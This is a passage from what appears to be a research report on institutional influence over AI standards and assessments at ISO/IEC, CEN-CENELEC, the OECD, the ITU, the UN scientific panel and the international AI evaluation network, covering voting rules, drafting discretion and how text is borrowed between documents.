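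The chair judges whether the members have reached consensus. Consensus requires no sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", and the committee's leaders decide case by case who counts as an important part. They must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but if they fail, they may record it and proceed. When in doubt, they can treat a two-thirds vote as sufficient. The chair can also skip the committee stage after consulting the secretariat and the project leader or convenor, although the Directives advise against this where it could compromise consensus.

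Officers have more discretion in deciding whether an objection counts as sustained opposition than in any other judgement in the process. A chair could treat an American complaint as sustained opposition and only record an identical one from Luxembourg in the minutes, and neither decision would clearly break a rule. Comparing such cases would be a good test of Stone's argument that powerful states get their way informally. However, a researcher would need the committee's minutes, and Roberts and Ziosi found that very little information about how standards are made is public. An appeal by the losing country would at least leave a record.

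The enquiry vote limits what the officers can do. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 participating members and nobody else voted, it would take eleven votes against to stop a draft.

In the invented example of five governments choosing a compute threshold, consensus meant that every member had to accept the draft. ISO/IEC members have no such veto. If failing to adopt a standard is as bad for the members as a threshold of 10^27, four of the five (80 per cent) would vote for the staff's preferred 10^24 and one (20 per cent) would vote against. The draft would pass, as it did under a simple majority. The member who prefers 10^26 could no longer raise the threshold to 10^25 by refusing to accept the draft. It could still ask for a higher number in its comments, and the drafters' advantage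 would shrink if the working group listened.

A national body's vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. A body that thinks a standards committee should not decide some ethical question must therefore put that objection in technical terms. The committee manager makes the first judgement about whether the comments are technical. If they are not clearly so, the manager contacts the national body, and any disagreement they can't settle goes to the management board. At the proposal stage, however, the Directives forbid the secretariat to judge whether a member's reasons for voting no are valid. Barnett and Finnemore argued that staff gain authority partly by making decisions look apolitical, and this voting rule pushes members to make decisions look apolitical too.

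The Central Secretariat also cancels any project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months of entering the work programme, or the approval stage within 36. The usual comment period and enquiry ballot take 20 of those roughly 156 weeks, so drafting and the handling of comments can fill most of the rest. As cancellation gets closer, members who dislike a clause have to weigh it against having no standard at all, which helps whoever controls the draft. The committee manager can request a single extension of up to twelve months, and can therefore influence whether a contested draft survives by choosing whether to request it.

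### The European route to a harmonised standard

EU Regulation 1025/2012, under which CEN, CENELEC and ETSI develop harmonised standards, gives the Commission a role before, during and after the drafting. The Commission first writes a standardisation request in consultation with the standards bodies, national experts and recognised organisations that represent groups such as workers and small businesses. Policymakers told Hennessy and Mügge that a good deal of bargaining over process and substance takes place before the Commission issues the request. The AI request of May 2023 covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission issued an amended version in 2025, after the AI Act became law.

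After CEN and CENELEC accepted the request, JTC 21 and its five working groups, which include more than 1,000 experts, took on the drafting. Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 projects there in November 2025, 31 of which were meant to become harmonised standards. About 20 of SC 42's projects overlapped with this programme. Under a 2022 amendment to the Regulation, only representatives of the national standards bodies may make decisions on requested standards. The Commission had complained that some multinational companies held more votes in ETSI than the bodies that represent all the stakeholders. The amendment covers only decisions, and company employees still help draft standards in JTC 21.

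Independent consultants usually check finished draft standards against the law, but the European Commission is doing this itself for the AI Act. In reply to questions from the Ombudsman, the Commission said that its AI Office has the necessary technical expertise and can also call on the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It added that under the older system the consultants had often found problems only when a draft was ready for citation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed and commented on all the draft AI standards together, while JTC 21 was still writing them.

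After the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the European Parliament or a member state can still object. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor the development of harmonised standards in detail. The Commission accepts this, but maintains that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows EU law and fulfils the request. In practice, legal compliance is hard to separate from technical content. For example, an official who tells a working group that its method of measuring bias would not satisfy the AI Act is making both a legal and a technical point.

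Seven officials are registered with JTC 21 as "European Counsellors", who are non-voting observers. Five of them belong to the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. According to the European Commission, they attend plenary and working-group meetings, explain the law to the experts and look for problems that might later prevent citation, but take no part in drafting.

### What people in the process told researchers

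Hennessy and Mügge examined more than fifty documents and conducted ten off-the-record interviews between October 2024 and March 2025. They spoke to four policymakers, two JTC 21 standard-setters, two people from civil society, a journalist and an academic, chosen largely by who was willing to talk. Most of the documents came from European public bodies. These sources are reasonable evidence of what the Commission can do to a standards body, but weak evidence of how often it does so.

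Hennessy and Mügge sort the Commission's methods into six types, ranging from legal control to persuasion and pressure.

| Type of control | How the Commission has used it, or could |
|---|---|
| Formal authority | Recognising the three European standards bodies in law, and changing the rules on who may decide |
| Persuasion and agenda-setting | Promoting the idea of "trustworthy AI" from 2019, which later appeared in ISO/IEC and JTC 21 work |
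| Negotiation | Settling the terms of the AI request, including references to inclusiveness and expertise in fundamental rights |
| Material support | Helping to fund the European bodies, together with the four countries of the European Free Trade Association |
| Support through ideas and status | Convening a High-Level Forum on standards, and endorsing finished standards in the Official Journal |
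| Negative inducements | Criticising ETSI in public and giving it a secondary role in the AI request |

Having a method available does not mean that it worked. ETSI's income from the Commission and the Association fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023, but nobody explained the fall publicly, and it may be unrelated to the Commission's complaints about ETSI. One Commission policymaker said that officials win arguments in standard-setting by knowing the substance, not through political pressure. That may be true, but the Commission can refuse the finished standard, which gives its officials an obvious reason to prefer this account.

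In January 2025 the Commission's digital department told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that it was involved in AI standardisation "much more than usual". The department said officials followed discussions and monitored the work, which they could do without changing any text. Hennessy and Mügge report that officials went further, weighing in on working-group texts in both JTC 21 and SC 42 when those texts departed from the AI Act. They cite their two JTC 21 standard-setters and the campaign group's own report.

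The researchers nonetheless class intervention at committee level as "not observed" in their summary. No Commission employee holds a voting post in any AI standards committee, and because the meetings are confidential, the researchers could not verify what a few people had told them. They use the label to mean that they could not establish intervention, and they do not rule it out. The highlights at the top of their article are less cautious, presenting the EU as "actively participating in working group discussions". Officials can take part in a discussion without changing the result, but someone who read only the highlights would probably infer more influence than the interviews support.

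Official sources have since confirmed part of what the interviewees said. The European Commission acknowledges taking part in working-group meetings, giving legal advice and reviewing drafts. According to slides in a 2025 paper from the Council of the EU, the AI Office participates actively in the groups and continuously assesses whether the drafts meet the request. Officials therefore almost certainly comment on JTC 21's texts. To show that their comments changed a clause, a researcher would need those comments and the versions from before and after a review such as the one in February 2025.

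The evidence about SC 42 is weaker, because both standard-setters came from JTC 21 (although some experts sit on both committees). The Commission does have formal access to SC 42 as a category A liaison. Under the ISO/IEC rules, category A liaisons may comment on drafts, nominate experts to working groups and propose new standards, but may not vote.

The clearest disagreement over substance in the interviews concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Members of JTC 21 objected that it treats risk as operational risk, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and that it covers organisations and their processes, while the Act regulates products. According to Hennessy and Mügge, the pushback came from JTC 21's experts themselves. They may have agreed with the Commission's reading of the Act, or they may have expected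 it to refuse a standard that kept ISO's definition of risk. The interviews can't show which explanation is right. The same problem arises when a secretariat leaves out a clause it knows a powerful member would reject.

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed five times as many people, but they asked which AI standards exist, whether those standards suit advanced AI and whether the traditional standards bodies should write them. Such questions were unlikely to reveal that an editor or a committee manager had changed a particular text. The researchers included companies and governments that use standards, and organisations that compete with the traditional bodies, because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. One interviewee joked that some standards-makers see every problem as a job for ISO. Interviewees generally thought that the traditional bodies' technocratic procedures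 gave them a good reputation with governments and industry, which fits the theory of expert authority.

### Company experts and the missing list of employers

In a January 2025 report, *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory examined who sits on JTC 21 and argued that large technology companies were setting their own rules. It later complained to the Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". CEN and CENELEC defended their process that October, saying that JTC 21 had gathered the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, with people from industry, small businesses, universities and non-governmental organisations. They also pointed to a task group on inclusiveness that runs workshops, surveys and newsletters.

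Both descriptions could be accurate. A committee with 70 company employees and one person from each of 30 charities would have a wide range of participants, but most of the people available to draft would still work for companies. Settling the dispute would take a list of each expert's employer, the groups they attend and whether they serve as a convenor or editor. In May 2025 the campaign group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission's digital department answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. Its officials attend working-group meetings, so some of them presumably know who employs many of the experts.

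Even a full list of employers could mislead. Consultants may appear independent while working for a technology company, so the complaint also asked the Commission to make them name the clients they represent. The list also wouldn't show what each expert argued for. A company with ten experts might care about only one clause, or its engineers might disagree with its lobbyists.

Recognised civil society groups can join the committees and working groups of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC by right, but at ISO and IEC they must apply for liaison status, which needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members who vote. According to an official European report cited by Hennessy and Mügge, some ISO and IEC committees had turned down the European trade union confederation, a small-business association and an environmental group. The members made those decisions, so they are poor evidence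 of secretariat influence, but they affect how many people are present to challenge a convenor.

### The shortcut of October 2025

By the autumn of 2025 several of the AI standards were badly late. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC responded by taking over some decisions that JTC 21 would normally make. On 30 September they postponed registering new proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The boards accepted that some of these proposals met real market needs, but JTC 21 could not begin work on them until the responsible working group had dealt with the public enquiry comments on the requested standards.

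In mid-October CEN and CENELEC added a small drafting group to finish six delayed texts that the working groups would normally have written. The working groups received these texts for information and final comments, after which each draft would go to public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC also announced that drafts with a positive enquiry result would skip the separate formal vote, and that any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard. They called the measures exceptional and temporary, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

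This makes the European procedure similar to the invented threshold example, in which members could only accept or reject the staff's draft. A national body that disliked one clause at the enquiry stage could vote for the whole text and hope for a better second edition, or vote against it and risk further delay to a standard that companies were waiting for. The ordinary ISO/IEC rules allow technical changes after a successful enquiry, followed by another vote on the revised text. The shortcut thus gave more power to the small drafting group, and to whoever chose its members, just when failure had become more damaging. The working groups could still press for changes before the enquiry, but by then they were commenting on a draft that others had written.

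Objections came almost at once. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported on 23 October that several of the key people opposed the move. Hennessy and Mügge add that national bodies in Europe and the United States expressed concern. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted their institutional partners and the recognised civil society organisations, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

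Hennessy and Mügge include the decision in their discussion of the Commission's negative inducements and call it perhaps the most striking case of interference, but they add that it would be exceptional interference if the boards had acted under pressure from the Commission. They do not show that the boards did, and their interviews ended about seven months before the decision. The Commission wanted the standards sooner, but so did the companies that would have to comply with the Act, and the boards had their own reputation for punctuality to protect.

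EN 18286, the quality-management standard, is a weak test of the drafting group because it was only weeks from its public enquiry when the boards announced their decision. The six delayed drafts still had to go back to the working groups before their enquiries, so they will be more informative, especially if comparison with the earlier working-group drafts shows that the drafting group changed their substance as well as the speed of the work.

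### Who has the most room to choose

Convenors and editors probably have the most discretion over what an AI standard requires. They work on the text for months before most members read it, and the rules give them few instructions about wording. Commission officials have more power over a harmonised standard, since they can refuse to cite it, but that power helps them most where the Act is specific. If a draft ignored risks to fundamental rights, an official could point to the law. The Act gives the official much weaker grounds for preferring one statistical measure of bias to another, or for deciding how much bias may remain. The experts therefore have more freedom on the questions that legislators found too difficult or detailed to answer.

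Committee managers and their colleagues have discretion mainly over procedure. They propose what to do about comments, help the chair judge consensus and can ask for more time. This makes little difference to the text when the group agrees, but it can determine which version survives when the group is divided, particularly in SC 42, where no public authority can reject the finished text. However, the ISO/IEC rules make the chair responsible for judging consensus, and the chair need not be an employee of the secretariat.

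Companies benefit more from the discretion of convenors and editors when they employ those people and when the other experts are not paying attention. A convenor from a large AI developer may be able to do very little to favour the company in a well-staffed group of regulators, academics and competitors, but would find it much easier in a group of eight, half of whom had not read the draft.

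## Official records from the OECD, the ITU and the United Nations

The OECD, the ITU and the UN employ permanent staff, so researchers are less likely to mistake a host country's influence for the staff's than when studying an ISO/IEC committee. The three organisations also publish many of the mandates, draft resolutions and meeting summaries for their AI work. These documents are direct evidence about AI bodies and usually show what governments asked staff to do, but they are much less useful for finding out who first had an idea or who talked a government out of one.

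### The OECD's questionnaire for AI developers

In May 2023 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large, wealthy democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process to agree on a common approach to generative AI. The OECD's staff were involved from the start. The leaders wanted a quick survey of the opportunities and problems, and the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) reported their governments' answers to a questionnaire. The process then produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

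The code had no system for checking whether anyone followed it. In 2024 the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to "identify and develop appropriate mechanisms" for monitoring its use, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). This gave staff a lot of discretion, since they could have suggested interviews, outside audits or a public register. At their summit in Apulia, the G7 leaders then committed to a reporting framework developed with the OECD. The published papers don't show whether a government or an OECD official first suggested a questionnaire.

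The records also do not name the people who wrote the questions. The OECD "supported the development" of the draft, with advice from companies, universities, civil society groups and research institutes, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). That wording could mean that OECD staff wrote the text and others commented on it, or that others wrote it and OECD staff tidied it up. Either way, the writers had limited freedom over the subject matter, because they built the form around the code's 11 actions, which the G7 governments had already accepted, but they had more freedom over how much detail to ask for.

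Twenty organisations in ten countries tried the draft between 19 July and 6 September 2024. They included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and consulting firms that audit AI systems. Five of the ten countries were outside the G7, while two G7 members, France and Italy, had no participants. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the pilot version of the form, stated that the OECD Secretariat would collect and record participants' answers.

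Most of the changes the organisations asked for would have made the form easier to fill in. Fourteen wanted to merge repetitive questions, thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and links, and twelve wanted clearer instructions. Nine asked for explanations of key terms. Six wanted the form to match other voluntary schemes more closely, and six wanted more information about how the OECD and the G7 would use and share the answers. Four of this last group were worried about having to reveal commercial secrets.

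OECD staff wrote this summary, but the Italian government published it as the G7 presidency, so anyone measuring staff influence by counting documents with the OECD's name on the cover would miss it. The participating governments had also decided, sensibly, to keep the pilot answers confidential so that organisations would speak freely. As a result, outsiders can't check whether staff left out a complaint or exaggerated a minor one.

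The G7 governments kept responsibility for revising the framework. At least one request seems to have failed. Some participants wanted to choose between full disclosure and publication only in aggregate form, but the OECD now says it will publish the reports it receives. The answer to concerns about commercial secrets was that organisations should leave such information out.

The OECD launched the working version of the Hiroshima AI reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Nineteen companies' responses appeared that April, according to *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the first round produced 25 reports. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says version 2.0 is open to organisations that deploy or provide advanced AI systems as well as those that develop them. Organisations can now report at any time, and the OECD set 1 September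 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis.

In its launch statement, which IEU Monitoring (2025) reposted, the OECD promised "comparable information" about how companies manage AI risks. The form asks all respondents the same questions, on subjects that include risk identification, information security, governance, content authentication and safety research, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. A reader can therefore compare two companies' answers about incident reporting. But if one company wrote that it investigates every serious incident within three days, and the other that it has a committee for this purpose, the reader would learn something about their procedures but almost nothing about whose models are safer.

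Researchers could measure some of what staff contributed by comparing the first internal draft with the pilot version and then with the version of February 2025. This would miss ideas that were dropped before they reached a draft. For example, an official might think of asking companies for their test results, mention this to a delegate over lunch and then give up on the idea.

### How an explanation can become a definition

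The terms that confused the pilot's participants included "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Explaining them can determine what companies report, even though it looks like clerical work. For example, if a note beside the question limits significant incidents to those in which somebody has been hurt, a company whose model nearly helped a user break into a hospital's computers can leave the episode out, but it should report the episode if the note includes near misses. Once a few dozen organisations have filled in the form, they share the note's definition, whether or not any government voted on it.

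The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor tracks events around the world. Someone has to decide when an event counts as an incident and when it is only a hazard.

Governments can also explicitly back definitions. The OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) describes how, in early 2022, the organisation's digital policy committee turned an informal group of experts into an official body, the Working Party on AI Governance. The OECD's other AI expert groups contribute to its programme through this working party. Government delegates can therefore receive a definition that staff and experts have largely settled together. Drafting power should matter here, because a delegate who dislikes one phrase has to reopen a text that dozens of specialists have already accepted. Whether it has mattered in practice would depend on what the delegates changed and whether staff had anticipated their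 objections.

### What the ITU's standardisation bureau can do without a vote

The bureau's staff cannot adopt ITU recommendations, which is the members' job, but they have far more freedom to organise meetings, publish reports and build tools such as the AI Standards Exchange Database. The ITU presented the database on 11 July 2025, during a panel at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. Bilel Jamoussi, the bureau's deputy director, moderated the panel. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* lists the speakers as Seizo Onoe, who directs the bureau; the UN's technology envoy; the heads of three other standards organisations; and one national government official, from the UK.

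At its launch, the database covered standards from the ITU, ISO, IEC, the engineers' association IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, and other standards bodies were considering joining, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Neither of these accounts mentions a vote by members. The bureau probably didn't need one, since listing a standard that another organisation has already adopted doesn't oblige anybody to follow it.

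A catalogue can still affect which standards governments use. A small country's ministry with two people working on AI might search the database for a way to test language models. They may find F.748.44, the ITU's own recommendation on benchmarking, but they would not find the guidance on automated evaluations from the international network of AI institutes, because the network isn't one of the five contributing bodies. The people who decided which organisations to include, and how to label their standards, would have steered the ministry towards the ITU's text without any official having to recommend it.

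This would be agenda-setting, although nobody has shown that it happens. To find out, a researcher would need the database's search records, or a government that could explain where it first found a standard it later adopted. It would also matter whether the bureau's staff chose the five bodies or accepted those willing to share their catalogues.

The ITU's officials have gone further in convening people than in building databases. In July 2026 its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, joined Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce to unveil an AI for Good Global Commission. The commission cannot make rules, but Stokel-Walker reports that its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. This is roughly what orchestration theory would lead one to expect from an organisation that has few powers of its own and wants to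 bring influential partners together. The commission does not include the American or Chinese governments, academics or civil society groups. Some of the academics and civil society groups complained in an open letter, which suggests they thought membership was worth having.

### What governments decided in Doha

Governments control the ITU through its Plenipotentiary Conference every four years and a Council of 48 member states in between. The 2022 conference adopted a resolution on AI, and the secretary-general has reported to the Council on what staff have done under it. For the Council's 2026 session, the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* grouped the work into three areas: solutions and knowledge; skills and capacity; and standards and policy. It invited the Council only to "note the document", although staff had asked in a separate paper for extra money for AI.

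Noting a report is a weak form of supervision. A Council that notes a list of forty projects has had a chance to object, and staff can later point out that nobody did, but it has not approved each project. The Council has stronger controls over plans and money. At the same session, it approved the ITU's operational plan for 2027 and endorsed a draft strategic plan for the next conference, according to the ITU (2026).

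That conference met in Doha in November 2026, and 179 member states took part. They agreed by consensus that the ITU should support the development of international AI standards, promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from it, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026) reports that they also approved strategic and financial plans for 2028–2031.

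Standards and skills appeared in the secretary-general's report in the spring and again in the governments' priorities in the autumn. The governments may just have been repeating themselves, since the staff were reporting on work under a resolution that governments had passed in 2022. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that governments adopted the staff's programme. The financial plan might provide better evidence. If staff asked for a particular AI budget and got most of it over the objections of governments that wanted to spend less, that would suggest influence more strongly than shared themes do.

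Members also choose the ITU's top officials. In Doha they re-elected Bogdan-Martin and Onoe, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Governments that strongly disliked the database or the AI work could have backed another candidate. But re-election is weak evidence of what members think of that work, because a director of standardisation is responsible for much besides AI.

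### How the UN chose its forty scientists

The idea of a UN scientific panel on AI came partly from inside the organisation. The Secretary-General had convened a temporary advisory body of experts, which proposed a panel in 2024, and governments agreed that September to create one. This resembles Johnson's finding that people from existing organisations help to design new ones, although here outside experts put their names to the proposal. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations between governments over the details.

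Their drafts show how the rules for choosing members changed. The table compares three versions: the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), from June 2025; the fourth revision, published in July; and the resolution that governments adopted on 26 August, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

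| | June draft | July draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary-General recommends | A "closed list" of 40 | A list of 40 | A list of 40 |
| Nominations by governments | Deserve "due consideration", as do other nominations | No mention | Deserve "due consideration" |
| Candidates' conflicts of interest | Encourages disclosure | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure |
| Who is excluded | Nobody | UN employees, and a third person from any one affiliation | The same, and a third person of any one nationality |

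Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in choosing the experts, while richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the panel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The reference to government nominations disappeared in July and returned in August, which looks like a concession to the developing countries. The ban on UN employees directly limited the staff by preventing them from putting their own colleagues on the panel. But the drafts don't show who proposed any of these changes, and UN officials may have advised the negotiators on some of them.

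The Secretary-General's office accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described an unpaid post and listed the relevant fields of expertise, from machine learning and robotics to ethics and international law. Applicants were asked to submit a form and a short CV, both in English. The Assembly had asked only for expertise "in artificial intelligence and related fields", so whoever wrote the call had to decide which fields were related. More than 2,600 people applied from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, so staff had to turn down about 98 or 99% of them.

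The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which is part of the UN Secretariat, seem to have shared the screening of candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The clearest source is Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*, which deserves some caution because it is a machine-written summary of a UN press briefing. But FCT's *Call for applications for the Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Portugal's science funding agency, also names the three together. The UN's account lists the criteria, including expertise and a balance of regions and sexes, but doesn't give scores, a shortlist or the number of successful candidates whom governments had nominated.

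The criteria left a lot of room for judgement. For example, if the last place could go to either a computer scientist from Kenya or a lawyer from Peru, both excellent, and both regions could use another member, neither regional balance nor balance between disciplines would decide between them. A choice like this would have affected who wrote the assessment, and there is very unlikely to be a public record of it. The final list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

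The General Assembly appointed all forty members of the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel and an associated series of government talks a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Six months earlier, the Assembly had adopted without a vote the resolution that created the panel. The UN's summary gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

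Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, alleging that he had close ties to Russian state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The word "closed" had disappeared from the resolution by July 2025, but the Assembly still voted on the forty names as a single list. Ukraine, much like the governments in the invented threshold example, could therefore accept or reject the list but not amend it. Neznamov got his seat with everyone else. Whoever assembles such a list has considerable power, because a government has to object strongly to one name before it will vote against the other 39.

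The defeat of the United States is weak evidence against Stone's theory that powerful states get their way informally when they care enough. The panel can't bind anyone, so the United States could ignore its reports and lost very little by being outvoted.

### Who helped write the July 2026 assessment

The panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and released its first assessment on 1 July. It had so little time because it had to present its report at talks that governments had already scheduled for that month in Geneva. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years to produce an assessment. In its *FAQ*, the UN promised an "inaugural annual report" for Geneva. The panel released a preliminary report instead, with the first comprehensive one to follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

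Forty unpaid scientists with other jobs had four months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its last pages list the people who helped them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and the head of ODET, coordinated the secretariat. Three people from the United Nations University, a UN research organisation, provided "Editing and Drafting Support". Nine rapporteurs came from UNESCO, the ITU, the UN's human rights office, its industrial development organisation and its peacekeeping department. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, contributed money or help in kind.

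According to a footnote, the three drafters reported to the panel on the content and language of the text, and to their university on administrative matters. They also had to meet the secretariat's deadlines and share what they produced. If a panel member and an ODET official disagreed about a sentence on the risks of AI agents, the drafter was supposed to follow the panel member. This arrangement separates responsibilities more carefully than the ISO/IEC rules require for an editor, who may work for a company with an interest in the standard.

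The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. The report adds that the panel had "full discretion" over what to include. There is no reason to doubt these statements about formal power, but staff could still have considerable informal influence. A drafter who helps turn the discussions at more than 60 online meetings into a single report has to choose which points to put first and which to leave out. The scientists could restore an omitted point if they remembered it and had time to object.

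Gill's office presumably saw drafts, since the drafters had to share their work with the secretariat. An official might have suggested by phone that a paragraph about one country's companies was too blunt, and a scientist might have agreed and cut it without anyone outside knowing. The panel could answer many questions about staff influence by publishing each draft with the comments on it, although this would leave out phone calls and paragraphs that scientists decided not to write.

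Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the arrangement is inadequate. They note that ODET has its own policy mandate and call for a firewall between it and the scientific work. They also want the panel to publish how it settles disagreements, what interests its members have and how much each donor gave. They state that the missing information is not evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

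Tucker and colleagues find it unclear why the report gives so much space to the most advanced AI systems and to catastrophic risks, and they note that these emphases match the research interests of some prominent panel members. Their criticism is convincing as an argument about transparency, but it is less helpful for deciding whether staff influenced the text. If the members' interests explain the emphases, the scientists shaped the report and a firewall around the secretariat would have made no difference. A priority that UN agencies had and the panel's members did not would be better evidence of staff influence, but forty people from 37 countries have such varied interests that it would be hard to find one.

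### The British secretariat of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a similar scientific effort that began earlier, had a very different kind of secretariat. The UK government commissioned the report around the time of its 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired it. According to the interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the secretariat consisted of British government staff at the UK's AI Safety Institute and one person from Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. A panel of representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN oversaw the work. The British technology ministry also gave operational support to the January 2025 edition.

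A host-state secretariat like this one can work quickly because its staff have one employer and one budget, whereas the UN had to assemble people from at least seven offices and agencies and find donors to pay for some of the work. But with a host-state secretariat, it is again difficult to tell the staff's preferences from the host government's. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2024) states that its writers had full discretion over its content. The UN later used nearly the same words about its own panel, and both statements leave open the same questions about help with drafting.

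The two reports also share people and ideas. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and Hoda Heidari, one of the interim report's writers, is a member. Both the UN's assessment and the 2026 edition of the safety report describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must act before they have the evidence they want. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the phrase from the safety report. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that Bengio worked on both reports, though the texts alone might suggest that one secretariat had borrowed from the other.

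## Where the text of AI evaluation protocols comes from

Shared wording is weak evidence of who influenced whom when the same person worked on both texts, as Bengio did on the two scientific reports. It is stronger evidence when one text is clearly older and the newer one names it as a source. In July 2026, the network of government testing institutes released guidance on testing AI models, which meets both conditions. This is direct evidence about an AI body, although nearly all of it comes from the governments involved.

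A researcher comparing texts in this way puts an international document beside the national ones that came before it and notes what the writers borrowed, added and left out. The researcher then has to ask who could have chosen differently. Two guides that both recommend reporting a margin of error may be unrelated, because any competent statistician would give that advice. A shared arbitrary detail is better evidence of copying. If a national guide recommends seven attempts at each question and a later international guide does too, somebody probably copied the number, since there is no strong reason to prefer it to six or eight. The copying mattered only if a different number would have changed someone's results.

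### An American draft and a British coordinator

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was founded in November 2024 and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator. The UK government presented the new name as reflecting a renewed focus on the science of measurement. In its announcement, the government said the coordinator would have a part in "helping shape" the members' work, but mentioned no power to make decisions for them.

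The United States also has a claim to a leading role. Its member institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. CAISI founded the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

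On 30 January 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary best practice for testing language models and AI agents. Two weeks later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published eight areas of consensus from San Diego. The UK's AI Security Institute explained them in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and promised to lead the work of turning them into fuller guidance later that year. The Network published that guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July, when its members met in Seoul.

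### What the writers kept, renamed and dropped

The July guidance states that it builds on NIST AI 800-2, an American draft. It mentions the draft about ten times before the bibliography, usually to refer readers to it for more detail.

The Network's guidance also borrows the structure of NIST's draft. NIST divided its draft into three parts, on defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, on implementing and running evaluations, and on analysing and reporting results. The guidance has the first two in the same order, with nearly the same headings. It also credits NIST with three principles for designing a protocol: results should be comparable across models, the test should resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost.

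Another passage comes from the February consensus. AISI's first principle was that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they build or run a test, and state this in their reports. The July guidance repeats this almost word for word, but adds that the reason for testing must be "well-defined". Its introduction also reuses the opening lines of AISI's February post, so British officials, or someone working from their text, probably wrote at least the introduction. Every page of the guidance is marked "OFFICIAL", which the British government uses for routine documents, but the Australian government does too.

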